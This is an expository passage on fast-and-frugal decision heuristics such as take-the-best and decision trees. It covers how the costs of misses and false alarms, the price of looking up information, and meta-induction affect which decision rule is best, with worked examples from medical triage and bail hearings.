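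One way to choose is to follow whichever method has the best record so far, which is take-the-best with methods in place of cues. This can fail if the methods' success rates keep oscillating, because a method may take the lead just before it starts to do badly. Schurz and Paul Thorn instead combine the methods' predictions, weighting each method by how its record compares with the combination's. This meets the standard in every environment, though it may lag slightly behind the best method at first. A long-run guarantee is much less useful to someone who faces only a few decisions of a given kind.

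## Whose costs decide which rule is best?

A percentage of right answers counts every mistake the same. That is fair for city populations, because wrongly naming Hamburg is no worse than wrongly naming Cologne. It is rarely fair when classifying a single case, such as a patient who may be ill. A miss, which is calling an ill person healthy, can have very different consequences from a false alarm, which is calling a healthy person ill. Clare Harries and Mandeep Dhami raised this in a commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer's précis, and doubted that anyone should recommend simple rules to doctors or judges on overall accuracy alone.

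Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. Rule X misses 5 of the ill and falsely flags 300 of the healthy. Rule Y misses 20 and falsely flags 90. The clinic could also flag nobody, or everybody:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Best when one miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 100 | 0 | 90% | fewer than 1.1 false alarms |
| Rule Y | 20 | 90 | 89% | 1.1 to 14 false alarms |
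| Rule X | 5 | 300 | 69.5% | 14 to 120 false alarms |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 900 | 10% | more than 120 false alarms |

The last column gives each rule's total cost if a miss costs as much as c false alarms. The total is 5c + 300 for rule X and 20c + 90 for rule Y, and these are equal when c = 14. When c is higher, X is the better rule, although its accuracy is almost 20 points lower. Judged by accuracy alone, the best rule is to flag nobody, which makes the screening pointless.

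### Patient, hospital and insurer

The clinic can't determine c from the screening results. Bornmann and Marewski (2019), in *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics*, describe who is affected when a doctor unnecessarily sends a patient with chest pain to a coronary care unit. The patient risks infection, the hospital or the insurer pays for the bed, and the unit may become overcrowded.

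The parties could disagree about the clinic's two rules, as some invented figures show. An insurer that pays €2,000 for each needless stay and €20,000 for the late treatment of each missed patient has a c of 10, so it prefers rule Y. A patient who thinks a miss is as bad as 50 needless stays prefers rule X. A hospital that worries mainly about lawsuits over missed cases might put c above 120 and admit everybody. Once its beds are full, though, each needless admission keeps out someone else, which lowers its c.

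Bornmann and Marewski point out that the same rule can give different results in a population where the condition is rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 people were ill and both rules kept their error rates, choosing X over Y would prevent 3 misses but cause about 229 more false alarms. The break-even point would rise from 14 to about 76, so the patient with a c of 50 should now prefer rule Y.

Researchers sometimes report balanced accuracy to avoid choosing a c, but this measure has a cost ratio built in. It averages the share of ill people a rule catches and the share of healthy people it clears. With nine healthy people for every ill one, each miss therefore counts as much as nine false alarms, whether or not anyone involved agrees with that ratio. By this measure, Y beats X by 85% to 81%.

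### How a tree trades one error for the other

Fast-and-frugal trees apply the method of take-the-best to a single case. A person asks questions about the case and stops at the first answer that settles it, whereas take-the-best stops at the first cue on which two options differ. An answer that settles the case is called an exit. Every question has one exit except the last, which has two, so a tree with m questions has m + 1 exits. Paramedics in New York used a tree like this on 11 September 2001 to separate injured people who needed treatment immediately from those who could wait. Its first question is whether the person can walk. It has five questions and six exits, while a tree with a separate exit for every combination of answers would have 32.

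Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, showed that the exits determine how a tree trades misses against false alarms. With three questions in a fixed order, the first two exits can each lead to a flag or to an all-clear, which makes four possible trees. The table applies them to the clinic's 1,000 people. It assumes that each question is about a warning sign found in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and that the signs are independent within each group:

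| First exit | Second exit | Who gets flagged | Misses | False alarms | Best of the four when c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-clear | All-clear | People with all three signs | 49 | 7 | below 2.25 |
| All-clear | Flag | People with the first sign and at least one other | 23 | 65 | 2.25 to 9 |
| Flag | All-clear | People with the first sign, or with both of the others | 7 | 209 | 9 to 36 |
| Flag | Flag | People with any sign | 1 | 439 | above 36 |

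Each tree flags everyone that the tree above it flags, plus some others, so moving down the table can only reduce misses and increase false alarms. Luan and colleagues proved more generally that if two trees use the same questions in the same order, the one that flags at the first exit where they differ will flag at least as many ill people and at least as many healthy people. With five questions, for example, a tree that flags at the first exit and clears at the next three will flag at least as many of each group as a tree that clears at the first and flags at the next three.

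Someone choosing a tree needs to know only roughly which error is worse, not the exact value of c. In simulations with three cues, Luan and colleagues gave 10 points for each right decision and took away 10 for each error, or 50 for the more serious kind. The tree with two flag exits scored highest when misses were the more serious error, but far below the other three trees when false alarms were. The trees also predicted new cases better than a statistically ideal combination of all three cues until the ideal method had about 200 cases to learn from.

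In the same simulations, a majority rule, which flags a case if most of its cues do, earned less than the best trees when one type of error was more serious than the other. Luan and colleagues attribute this to its fixed cut-off. But a person who counts warning signs can move the cut-off by requiring one, two or three signs. In the clinic example, flagging everyone with at least two signs gives about 10 misses and 94 false alarms, which is better than all four trees for any c between 2.25 and 36. The example favours counting, since the three signs are equally reliable and independent. Still, adjustable exits aren't a special advantage of trees, because a counting rule's cut-off can be adjusted too.

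### Two trees for heart patients

Breiman and colleagues built a decision tree for heart-attack patients that uses blood pressure, age and heartbeat. Its first exit classes a patient as high risk, and its second classes a patient as low risk. Todd and Gigerenzer praise the tree's accuracy, but a doctor can't learn from an accuracy figure how many patients in danger the tree would class as low risk.

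Another tree, from Michigan, deals with the earlier decision of whether to send a patient with chest pain to the coronary care unit. According to *The power of simplicity*, doctors at one hospital sent about 90% of these patients to the unit, although only about 25% needed it, so at least 65 of every 75 patients who didn't need the unit went there anyway. The doctors wanted to protect themselves from lawsuits. If patients can sue a doctor for a miss but a false alarm does her no harm, sending everybody is the best rule for her, even if it is bad for the hospital.

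The hospital tried giving its doctors the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a chart of some 50 probabilities with a pocket calculator that ran a logistic regression. It allocated patients better than the doctors had, but they disliked using a tool they didn't understand. Two researchers, Lee Green and David Mehr, then designed a tree:

- If the electrocardiogram shows a change in the ST segment (part of the trace of each heartbeat), the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
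- Otherwise, if chest pain is not the main complaint, the patient goes to a regular bed.
- If it is, the patient goes to the unit if any one of five other warning signs is present, and to a regular bed if none is.

Green and Mehr's *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) summarises a trial of the instrument's probabilities, printed on cards. Junior doctors at a 100-bed rural hospital had the cards in alternate weeks for a year, during which 89 patients arrived with a suspected shortage of blood to the heart. The cards made no difference to where patients went. The trial did not test the tree, which *The power of simplicity* presents as the replacement for the chart.

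Use of the unit had already dropped at least six months before the trial, after the doctors heard a talk explaining the instrument. The odds of a patient going to the unit fell by about five-sixths, which would reduce a rate of 90% to about 60%. The doctors now matched the instrument's best performance on both kinds of error, whether or not they used the cards. Green and Mehr thought the talk might have helped the doctors focus on the right cues. This is encouraging for teaching simple strategies, but it isn't a test of the tree.

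The evidence for the tree comes from the records of those 89 patients. Luan and colleagues cite Green and Mehr's finding that it was more accurate overall than a logistic regression with eight cues. They also calculated how all four arrangements of its exits would have done on the same data. The tree as designed missed nobody who needed the unit. Judging from their figures, about 15 of the 89 patients needed it, and the tree also sent about 47% of the others there. With two flag exits it would still have missed nobody, but it would have sent about 87% of the others, so on these data the original arrangement is better however serious a miss is.

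However, a perfect record on 15 patients is weak evidence of safety. A tree that misses one ill patient in ten would still catch all 15 about a fifth of the time. Green and Mehr also built the tree from these same patients' records, so the result shows only how well the tree fits the data used to build it.

Other researchers tested a different simple rule for heart patients in a working emergency department and measured the two errors separately. *Decision rule improves cardiac triage* reports that doctors sent 21% of the patients who turned out to have no major complications to a less intensive ward before the rule was introduced, and 36% afterwards. Of the patients with major complications, 8 out of 9 went to a closely monitored bed before the change, and 33 out of 35 afterwards. The saving in beds is clear, but nine patients are far too few to show whether the rule made anyone safer. A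 2024 review, *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain*, still describes the problem as unresolved, partly because chest pain has so many possible causes.

The courts also affect whether a doctor can risk following a simple rule. In another commentary on the précis, the legal scholar Christoph Engel imagines a doctor who uses Breiman's tree to class a patient as low risk. The patient dies the next day, and his relatives sue, pointing to the many tests the doctor left out. The hospital's best defence would be that hospitals using all the tests made less accurate decisions on average. But courts usually ask whether a doctor gave state-of-the-art treatment, and they would find it hard to verify that a rule works well in one particular hospital. Engel suggests that patients could agree in advance to the use of rules approved by a medical association. This would lower the doctor's cost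 of a miss, bringing it closer to the cost for everyone else.

### Bail decisions in London

In court, one person decides and another bears most of the cost of a mistake. Dhami studied 342 bail hearings by 116 judges in two London courts, and published the results in 2003. Luan and colleagues describe her main finding. The judges could have drawn on 25 cues, but a tree with three questions both fitted and predicted their decisions better than a linear model that used all 25. For one of the courts the questions were:

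1. Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions?
2. Did a previous court impose conditions or keep the defendant in custody?
3. Did the police impose conditions or keep the defendant in custody?

A single yes led to a punitive decision, meaning custody or bail with conditions. Only a defendant with three noes got unconditional bail. The other court's tree differed in one question.

All three questions are about what another authority has already decided or requested, not what the defendant did or is likely to do. The rule may have protected the judges more than it served the defendants. Like the doctors in Michigan, a judge faces consequences for only one of the two possible errors. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, and she can't say she was following the prosecution's advice. Nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have come back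 for trial.

The study can't establish that motive, though. Police and prosecutors may have looked at the offence, the defendant's record and his ties to the area, in which case their requests sum up many of the other 22 cues. A judge who follows those requests might be protecting herself, saving time, or relying on people who know the case better. Her decisions also can't show which question she considered first or whether she stopped there, because when any yes leads to the same result, the order of the questions doesn't affect it.

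The tree successfully predicted what judges did. To find out whether the judges were right, researchers would need to know which defendants would have fled or committed another crime if released, and nobody can observe that for those kept in custody. The study therefore can't provide the numbers of misses and false alarms that a cost calculation needs.

A defendant who believes that he is entitled to a hearing on his own circumstances would have reason to object to the rule even if those numbers were good. Harries and Dhami distinguish two ideals of criminal justice. Under due process, a judge searches for all the available information, weighs it and combines it, much as a regression does. Under crime control, she concentrates on signs of guilt and handles cases quickly, which they call "conveyor belt justice". Harries and Dhami equate justice with due process.

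### Who may question the goal?

The sociologist Steve Fuller takes this complaint further in his commentary on the précis. He argues that the adaptive toolbox leaves out meta-rationality, his term for the ability to question the goal and setting of a decision. His example is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of people to Nazi concentration camps and defended himself by claiming that he had only tried to get the trains to their destinations. Eichmann may well have used efficient rules of thumb, but measuring how well his decisions achieved their goal wouldn't show what was wrong with them.

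Fuller also worries about settings that have shaped people's expectations in harmful ways. If a group has long been treated with suspicion, a rule that follows earlier decisions will continue that treatment, and each new decision will seem to confirm the last. The bail tree could work like this, since its questions are about what other authorities have done. Fuller complains that the Berlin group says almost nothing about who may challenge such a setting.

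Todd and Gigerenzer responded to Fuller's objection together with those of Engel and of Harries and Dhami. They accepted that accountability, legitimacy and due process were important additions to their own standards, and that fast and frugal decisions may conflict with some interpretations of the law. As a possible way forward, they mentioned legal scholar Richard Epstein's proposal to replace ever more detailed laws with about half a dozen simple rules, which he expected to cover 95% of cases. The proposal is relevant to Engel's concern about the law, but it doesn't provide a way to decide what a rule should aim at.

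Fuller's objection is a good one, but it limits what "best" can mean for any method, not just for simple rules. Someone who uses a regression to predict what police will request takes the goal for granted just as much as someone who uses the bail tree. A test of accuracy or cost can rank rules only after someone has decided what counts as an error and how bad each error is.

The people who choose a rule often don't bear the costs of its errors. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, published in 2026, discusses a tree that soldiers could use to judge whether a vehicle approaching a checkpoint is hostile, from cues such as the number of people inside and whether it slows down. Soldiers may die if the tree misses an attacker, but a false alarm endangers civilians, who have no say in where the tree's exits go.

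### Rules that people can inspect

Defenders of simple rules can partly answer Fuller by arguing that people can question a rule only if they understand it. Luan and colleagues argue that doctors can easily see how a tree works, and that doctors have resisted complex systems such as logistic regression partly because those systems lack transparency. Harries and Dhami have other doubts about simple rules, but they also think such rules would be far better decision aids than regression, because people can understand and apply them without help.

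Transparency also matters in how someone builds a rule. In *A Transparent, Simple AI Tool*, Martignon, Engel and Erickson observe that people often use machine-learning programs without knowing how the programs arrived at their classifications. Their method builds fast-and-frugal trees in steps that a user can follow.

A particular question is easier to challenge when the list is short. A defence lawyer who saw the bail tree could argue that it counts the same suspicion twice if the prosecution is only repeating the police's request. That argument would be harder to make against a table of 25 weights. But the London judges had no published rule. Dhami inferred the tree from their decisions, and defendants cannot contest a rule that exists only as a habit, even if it is simple.

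A published tree doesn't show how often it is wrong, so anyone who wants to challenge where its exits are placed also needs the number of misses and false alarms. *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, a 2026 study, presents two trees for predicting delirium after surgery from routine hospital data, one for use before the operation and one for the period around it. When several trees performed about equally well, the researchers chose one with fewer questions. Beside each tree they give the number of patients it classified rightly and wrongly in each direction, so a patient or hospital that disagrees about how serious a miss is can redo the calculation.

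## How do limits of time, money and knowledge change which rule is best?

Making a decision takes time, money or effort, and these count against a rule along with its mistakes. A person uses these resources in looking up each cue, whether she searches her memory or buys a blood test. She also uses them in learning the order of the cues or their weights, usually once for each environment, and in selecting a rule.

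The usual measure of frugality is the average number of cues looked up per decision. It counts every lookup equally, however much time or money each one takes. It also leaves out the work of ranking the cues, even when that means checking nine cues on thousands of pairs of cities.

Hogarth and Karelaia compared what five rules demand of a person who has three cues:

| Rule | Cue values she must look up | What she must know about weights |
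|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | all | exact weights |
| Equal weighting | all | nothing |
| Take-the-best | varies with the pair | the order of the cues |
| Top cue alone | one | which cue is best |
| CONF | varies with the pair | nothing |

Under Karelaia's CONF rule, a person checks cues until two favour the same option. With three cues, the order of checking doesn't change the answer, so the person doesn't need to rank the cues.

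Hogarth and Karelaia considered the weighted sum the most demanding of the five rules, partly because people apply weights inconsistently. They used studies of about 250 judgment tasks to estimate how well people apply them. People who try to weigh every cue generally do worse than they would with a suitable heuristic, unless they are unusually good at weighing. But they have to know which heuristic is suitable, and Hogarth and Karelaia argue that this requires "maps" of when to use each one.

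The time, effort or money needed to look up a cue depends on where the cue is. In a commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer's précis, the psychologist Mike Oaksford pointed out that a brain able to search memory for many facts at once could check nine cues as quickly as one. David Shanks and David Lagnado added that even regression can be done without arithmetic. If pegs on a board mark the data and elastic bands tie a thin rod to them, the rod settles on the regression line. Todd and Gigerenzer replied that people often have to search for cues one at a time, in memory or in the world. A doctor ordering tests plainly has to, so the number of lookups is a better measure of the time and money she spends than of a quiz player's effort.

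### What is one more right answer worth?

Suppose a lookup means checking one cue for both options, and every lookup takes the same amount of time or money. Let V be how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, measured in lookups. A more accurate rule is worth using if its gain in accuracy, multiplied by V, exceeds the number of extra lookups it needs.

For someone who already has the best weights for the objects in question, the fitting figures apply. Averaged over 20 data sets, regression was right 77% of the time with 7.7 cues, and take-the-best 75% with 2.4. Regression therefore needs 5.3 more lookups to gain two percentage points, and is the better choice only if V, the value of a right answer measured in lookups, is more than 5.3 / .02 = 265. If a lookup takes ten seconds, each additional right answer takes about 44 minutes of searching.

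Clare Harries and Mandeep Dhami objected that this comparison makes regression look more wasteful than it is. The Berlin group kept every cue in its regressions, although statisticians normally drop cues that contribute little. Regression models of people's judgments contain three significant cues on average. If a regression with three cues kept the whole two-point lead, the break-even point would fall from 265 to 30.

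On new objects, take-the-best gained six points over the Minimalist for 0.2 more cues, so it pays if V is above 3.3. That ignores the cost of learning the cue order. If learning it costs L lookups and the person then uses it for N decisions, the condition becomes

.06 × V > 0.2 + L/N.

Suppose she learns from 30 objects, about half of a typical data set. With 7.7 cues and a criterion value for each object, she needs 261 facts, which is as many as in 130 lookups. Suppose also that she knows the cue directions already, and that naive Bayes costs as much to learn as the cue order. These are the values of V for which each method is best, using the accuracies on new objects:

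| Decisions that share the learning cost | Toss a coin | Minimalist | Tallying | Take-the-best | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 15 | 15 to 138 | 138 to 3,263 | never | above 3,263 |
| 10 | below 15 | 15 to 138 | 138 to 326 | never | above 326 |
| 100 | below 15 | 15 to 25 | never | 25 to 265 | above 265 |
| 1,000 | below 12 | never | never | 12 to 265 | above 265 |

Regression is never best here, because tallying was more accurate with the same cues and needs no weights. Take-the-best is best when a person will face many similar questions and a right answer is worth a moderate number of lookups. For only a handful of questions, it isn't worth learning the order in which to check the cues.

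The boundaries are rough. If naive Bayes led take-the-best by one point instead of two, its break-even point would double to 530. Learning the cue order takes much less extra work for someone who already has to count right and wrong inferences to find the cues' directions, because the same counts give the order.

Finding a good cue order may take less computation than the number of possible orders suggests. Peltola and colleagues wrote a program that tries each cue in turn in every position and both directions. With nine cues, one round tests 162 arrangements out of about 186 million. On their four data sets, a single round was enough to find a good arrangement.

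### Facts that nobody can look up

Sometimes a fact isn't available at any price. The psychologists Erdfelder and Brandt, also commenting on the précis, deleted some of the cue values for the German cities at random and compared take-the-best with two Bayesian methods. One was naive Bayes, and the other used the exact probabilities for each combination of cue values. The simulated person recognised every city:

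| Method | 10% of cue values known | 50% known | 75% known | 100% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 55.4% | 66.8% | 70.9% | 74.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 58.7% | 69.5% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Exact probabilities | 58.9% | 71.9% | 76.6% | 80.1% |

In one of Erdfelder and Brandt's simulations, take-the-best matches naive Bayes only when the person knows all the facts. It does worse when facts are missing, probably because it treats an unknown value as negative, whereas the Bayesian methods average over the possible values. Todd and Gigerenzer objected to a different simulation, in which recognising a city was no guide to its size, but their objection doesn't affect this result.

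So patchy knowledge isn't in itself a reason to prefer take-the-best. But the Bayesian methods require the probability of each missing value given the known ones, and here those probabilities came from the full data on all 83 cities. A person who knows a tenth of the facts is unlikely to know those probabilities.

### Cues with different prices

If some cues cost more than others, validity may be the wrong way to order them. Take two cues with validities v₁ and v₂, discrimination rates d₁ and d₂, and prices p₁ and p₂. Assume that how one cue behaves doesn't depend on the other. Checking cue 1 first has two effects:

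- When both cues discriminate, cue 1 decides instead of cue 2, which changes accuracy by d₁d₂(v₁ − v₂).
- She now pays for cue 1 even when cue 2 would have settled the matter, which adds d₂p₁ to the average cost. She avoids paying for cue 2 whenever cue 1 settles it, which saves d₁p₂.

Cue 1 should go first if the gain in accuracy, multiplied by V, exceeds the net cost. Dividing by d₁d₂ turns this into a score for each cue,

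V × v − p/d,

and the cue with the higher score goes first. The term p/d is the average price of settling one question with that cue. A cue that scores less than V/2 isn't worth checking at all, because guessing is better.

In the task of judging which of two German cities is larger, the "exposition site" cue has a higher validity than the football cue (.91 versus .87) but a lower discrimination rate (.25 versus .30). Let V be the gain from a right answer over a wrong one, measured in units of the cost of one ordinary lookup. If each cue costs one lookup, "exposition site" should go first when V is above 17. If checking it requires a trip to an archive that costs as much as ten ordinary lookups, V has to exceed 917.

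Even equal prices can upset validity order. "National capital" settles only 82 of the 3,403 pairs, so each pair it settles costs about 41.5 lookups. It deserves first place only if V is above roughly 417. With a lower V, being right about Berlin doesn't repay all the fruitless checks. (The German cues aren't fully independent, so these figures are approximate.)

The seriousness of errors can also change which rule is best. Bullock and Todd, in *Made to Measure*, note that some decision problems occur much more often than others and some matter much more. Todd and Gigerenzer describe their simulation of animals foraging among edible and poisonous mushrooms. When the poison was not fatal, the best one-reason rules used as few cues as possible and let the animals eat a few bad mushrooms. When it was lethal, the animals still didn't have to weigh all the cues. One-reason rules could work, but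 they needed a different cue order that led the animals to avoid every poisonous mushroom.

### Should a person calculate when to stop?

Working out these scores already involves comparing costs with benefits. Doing so before every lookup is called optimisation under constraints, which means searching for information until the expected cost of more search exceeds its expected benefit. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that this can require more knowledge and computation than unlimited rationality does.

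Stopping at the best moment reduces lookups but takes far more calculation than always checking every cue. When two cities are compared on nine yes-or-no cues, each cue favours the first city, favours the second or ties. A person who always checks all nine needs to know which city is probably larger for each of 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 possible patterns. For a person who wants to stop at the best moment, each cue may also be unchecked, which makes 4<sup>9</sup> = 262,144 situations. In each one, she has to know whether to stop and, if not, which cue to check next. She has to work this out backwards from the situations in which she has checked everything.

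Todd and Gigerenzer grant that some forms of optimisation under constraints are useful for analysing environments and setting a realistic standard. The biologist Alasdair Houston thought they still underrated it, because a simple rule can approach an optimum that the animal never calculates. In his example, an animal feeds in one patch after another. It does best by leaving each patch when its rate of gain there falls to the highest average rate it could achieve overall, but it doesn't know that rate. Houston and John McNamara studied a rule in which the animal starts with a guess, leaves when its rate of gain falls to that level, and then revises the guess based on how much food it got and how long that took.

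Suppose a bird collects 8√t berries in t minutes in a patch and needs four minutes to reach the next one. It does best to stay four minutes in each patch, which yields two berries a minute, including travel time. Now suppose it starts with a guess of one berry a minute and leaves each patch when its rate of collection falls to its guess. It stays 16 minutes in the first patch and averages 1.6. Using 1.6 as its new guess, it stays just over six minutes in the second patch and averages 1.95. After two visits it is close to the optimum, without having solved any equation.

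The optimal rule depends on the goal. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce discussed an employer who interviews up to 100 applicants in random order and can't return to anyone she has passed over. To maximise her chance of hiring the very best applicant, she should reject the first 37 and then hire the first one who is better than all of them. She succeeds 37% of the time, after 74 interviews on average. This rule is optimal only if she values the second-best applicant no more than the worst. If anyone in the top ten would do, she can reject only the first 14 before hiring the next one who is better than all of them. She then has an 83% chance of hiring someone from the top ten, after about 42 interviews.

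### Leaving the optimising to someone else

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths answer the complaint about excessive calculation with an approach called resource-rational analysis. A researcher lists the strategies a mind could use and assigns each one a penalty for the time and effort it takes. She then looks for the strategy with the highest expected value after subtracting the penalty. The person whose behaviour she wants to explain doesn't do this calculation and only has to use the strategy, which evolution or learning may have given him.

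The table of break-even points is a small analysis of this kind. It shows that take-the-best is the best rule for a person who faces 1,000 questions and for whom V is 100, even if he has never heard of naive Bayes. But the result depends on the list of rules, the price of a lookup, the cost of learning and the value of a right answer. If V is 300, naive Bayes is best instead. A researcher who chose V after seeing which rule people use could make almost any habit look optimal, so she needs to measure the costs separately, for example by timing people or asking what they would pay to avoid a lookup.

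Some process must also have done the optimising. *The roots of rationality* lists several processes that fit behaviour to an environment, including learning, markets, cultural evolution and thinking, which can take seconds. They don't all work equally well. Peter Hammerstein, a biologist who commented on the précis, pointed to experiments on the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overestimated what the item is worth. People kept making this mistake even after many auctions, so learning had not led them to the best strategy.

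Evolution has a different weakness, which is that it fits people to past risks. Howard Margolis suggested that refusing a gamble for a large gain made sense for people living on the edge of starvation, because a loss could kill them and they had few ways to store a surplus. Most people no longer live like that, but he thought the caution remains. He saw its effects in American drug approvals, which in his view give far more weight to the risk of side effects than to the lives lost through delay.

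Todd and Gigerenzer accept that evolution can select good heuristics. They object to the claim that people do the calculation in their heads, and they warn that a strategy that is optimal under a researcher's simplified assumptions may not be the best one when those assumptions don't hold.

Anyone who recommends take-the-best because it saves effort also assumes that the effort saved is worth more than the accuracy lost. A person who stops after 2.4 cues on average, when naive Bayes would be more accurate, acts as if a right answer were worth less than about 265 lookups. She may be unable to state such a figure, and it may be wrong to attribute one to her when the choice involves her children or friends, but the recommendation still depends on that assumption.

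### Choosing how to choose

Todd and Gigerenzer argue against optimisation on the grounds that a person who has to decide whether further search is worthwhile might also have to decide how long to think about that, and so on without end. The psychologist Aidan Feeney replied that heuristics can lead to the same regress, because someone with several heuristics must decide which one to use, and must first choose a way of deciding.

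Feeney saw no difficulty in explaining how a rule is chosen where evolution has fixed the choice, as with a bird that has only one way of deciding which chick to feed. In other cases, the task and the person's knowledge narrow the options. Someone who has no idea which cues are more reliable can't use take-the-best, for instance. Habit can settle much of the rest, since a familiar kind of question may prompt the rule the person used before. But Feeney pointed out that habit doesn't explain how people choose a method for solving problems unlike any they have met.

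The philosopher Adam Morton proposed using heuristics to choose between decision rules as well. His example is picking a restaurant when both price and quality matter. A person can stop at the first place with some feature that indicates either a good price or good food, without deciding how much quality is worth. Over many meals she will strike some balance between the two, but it will depend on the restaurants she comes across rather than on weights in her head. She can choose a decision rule the same way, by remembering which rules she used for which kinds of problem and picking one that was either fast enough or accurate enough. Each result gives her another case to draw on.

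Morton's proposal avoids having to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed. But a rule can pass his test by being either fast or accurate, so tossing a coin, which is always fast, would always pass. The proposal works only if the toolbox already excludes such rules, or if the person also requires some minimum accuracy.

Todd and Gigerenzer adopted the view that a person tries her heuristics in order of past success. They argued that the regress of deciding how to decide disappears once she stops looking for the best heuristic. They are right, but their opponents can give the same reply. Someone can also compare costs and benefits roughly, out of habit, without first asking whether the comparison is worth making. The regress is a problem for anyone who demands a justification for the choice at every level, whichever kind of rule she uses.

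How much effort to put into choosing a rule depends on how often the candidate rules disagree. Hogarth and Karelaia found that sensible rules gave different answers in 8 to 30% of the cases they examined. Suppose two rules disagree on 8% of questions, and on those the better rule is right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Using the better rule then raises accuracy by .08 × (.60 − .40), or 1.6 percentage points. If a correct answer is worth 100 lookups (V = 100), that gain is worth 1.6 lookups per question. If the rules disagree on 30% of questions, it is worth six. For a single question, choosing between the rules almost certainly takes at least as much effort as the gain is worth, but for a thousand questions some care is justified.

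Researchers on ecological rationality recommend take-the-best when cues overlap a lot and differ widely in validity, and weighted sums when the opposite is true. Schurz reports that he and Paul Thorn constructed exceptions in which take-the-best did better although the cues did not overlap, and others in which weighted sums did better although they did. The advice can also be hard to apply, because the relevant features of an environment may be hard to observe or may change without warning.

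### Following the methods' track records

Schurz and Thorn therefore prefer meta-induction, which combines methods and weights each by its past results. A method gets weight only if it has outscored the combination, and its weight is proportional to its lead. Suppose that after 100 questions the combination has scored 70%, take-the-best 74%, tallying 72% and the Minimalist 65%. Take-the-best leads the combination by 4 points and tallying leads it by 2, so take-the-best gets a weight of two-thirds and tallying one-third. The Minimalist gets zero because it scored below the combination.

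Their guarantee, that in the long run the combination does at least as well as the best method in the toolbox, has a short proof. Suppose a person has m methods, each prediction loses between 0 and 1 point, and averaging predictions never loses more than the average of their separate losses:

1. On each question, the combination loses no more than the weighted average loss of the methods that are ahead. Weighted by their existing leads, the new changes in those leads therefore add up to zero or less.
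2. When the leads change, the sum of their squares can then grow only by the squares of the new changes. Each change is at most 1, so the sum grows by at most m per question.
3. After n questions the sum is at most mn, so no method can be ahead by more than √(mn) points in total, or √(m/n) per question.

As n grows, √(m/n) shrinks to zero. On questions with two possible answers, she gets this guarantee on average if she picks an answer at random according to the weights. In the example, when take-the-best and tallying disagree, she would follow take-the-best two-thirds of the time.

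The guarantee is weak for short runs. With three methods and 100 questions, the combination could score as much as 17 points below the best method. The limit falls to two points, the average gap between take-the-best and tallying on the 20 data sets, after 7,500 questions. These are worst cases, and the combination will often do much better.

Meta-induction is also not frugal. To keep every method's record up to date, she has to work out what each would have answered, which requires looking up all the cues that any of them uses. If tallying is in the toolbox, she has to look up every cue for every question. She also has to find out the right answer after each question. She could compare the methods for a while and then keep only the best one, but she would lose her protection against later changes in the environment.

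Some other ways of combining methods do better in particular environments. Schurz and Thorn advise adding any such method to the toolbox and continuing to apply their weighting to the larger set, but the proof assumes a fixed number of methods. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction* (2022) that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can deal with a growing pool of methods. A newly learned heuristic has no record on earlier questions, and each addition loosens the limit of √(m/n).

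Recent debate is mostly about the larger claim that meta-induction answers David Hume's question of why past success should be any guide to the future. Schurz first proves that meta-induction is optimal, then argues that it favours ordinary induction because ordinary induction has been the most successful method so far. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, disputes the second step, arguing against the claim that the justification carries over from meta-induction to ordinary induction. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, raises two further problems for the approach. The second step matters for take-the-best because relying on a cue's validity is ordinary induction. The proof supports continually combining methods according to their records, but doesn't by itself justify trusting any one of them.

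*Solomonoff induction* (2026) extends the idea of combining methods to every method that a computer could run. The methods predict with probabilities, and a forecaster who gave probability q to what happened loses log(1/q). If a method starts with weight w, the combination gives any series of outcomes at least w times the probability that the method gave it. The combination's total loss therefore exceeds the method's by at most log(1/w), however long the series. With three equally weighted methods, this limit is log 3, about the loss from predicting 1.6 fair coin tosses, which is a far better guarantee than √(m/n).

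To use it with take-the-best, a person would have to attach a probability to each answer. The cue's validity is an obvious choice, but "national capital" has a validity of 1, and the loss from a wrong answer given a probability of 100% is infinite. The combination of all computable methods is also impossible to compute. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can calculate its next prediction and produce whichever outcome the predictor gave the lower probability. The predictor then does no better than chance, while a method built to predict that program's output is always right. Anyone who has to reach an answer must therefore start from a limited set of methods.

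## Do people use take-the-best, and when?

People's answers can often match take-the-best even if nobody uses it, because sensible decision rules agree on most questions. If a woman says that Hamburg is larger than Cologne, she may have stopped at the state capital cue, as take-the-best requires, or weighed all nine cues and found Hamburg slightly ahead.

To tell the rules apart, researchers ask questions on which the rules give different answers, or they hide the cues and record which ones people open. This record can mislead, because someone who weighs the cues also has good reason to open the most valid one first and may not need them all. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that she can keep a running score and stop once the remaining cues can't reverse it. Suppose she weights four cues by their validities of .80, .75, .70 and .69. If the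 first two both favour company A, then A leads by 1.55. The other two can add at most 1.39 to company B, so she stops after two cues. With take-the-best she would have stopped after one. The best evidence is therefore what people do after they find a cue that discriminates.

### Paying for cues

In 2003 Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, reported three experiments with those four validities. People predicted which of two invented companies had the more profitable shares, using yes-or-no cues such as whether the company had financial reserves. They practised on 60 pairs with all the cues visible. Then they judged all 120 possible pairs, paying a penny for each cue they wanted to see:

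| Experiment | People | Prize for a right answer | Told the order of the cues | Outcome | Questions on which they kept buying after a cue had discriminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cheap cues | 8 | 10p | no | partly random | 64% |
| 1, expensive cues | 8 | 5p | no | partly random | 15% |
| 2 | 12 | 5p | yes | partly random | 44% |
| 3 | 24 | 5p | yes | fixed by the cues | 25% |

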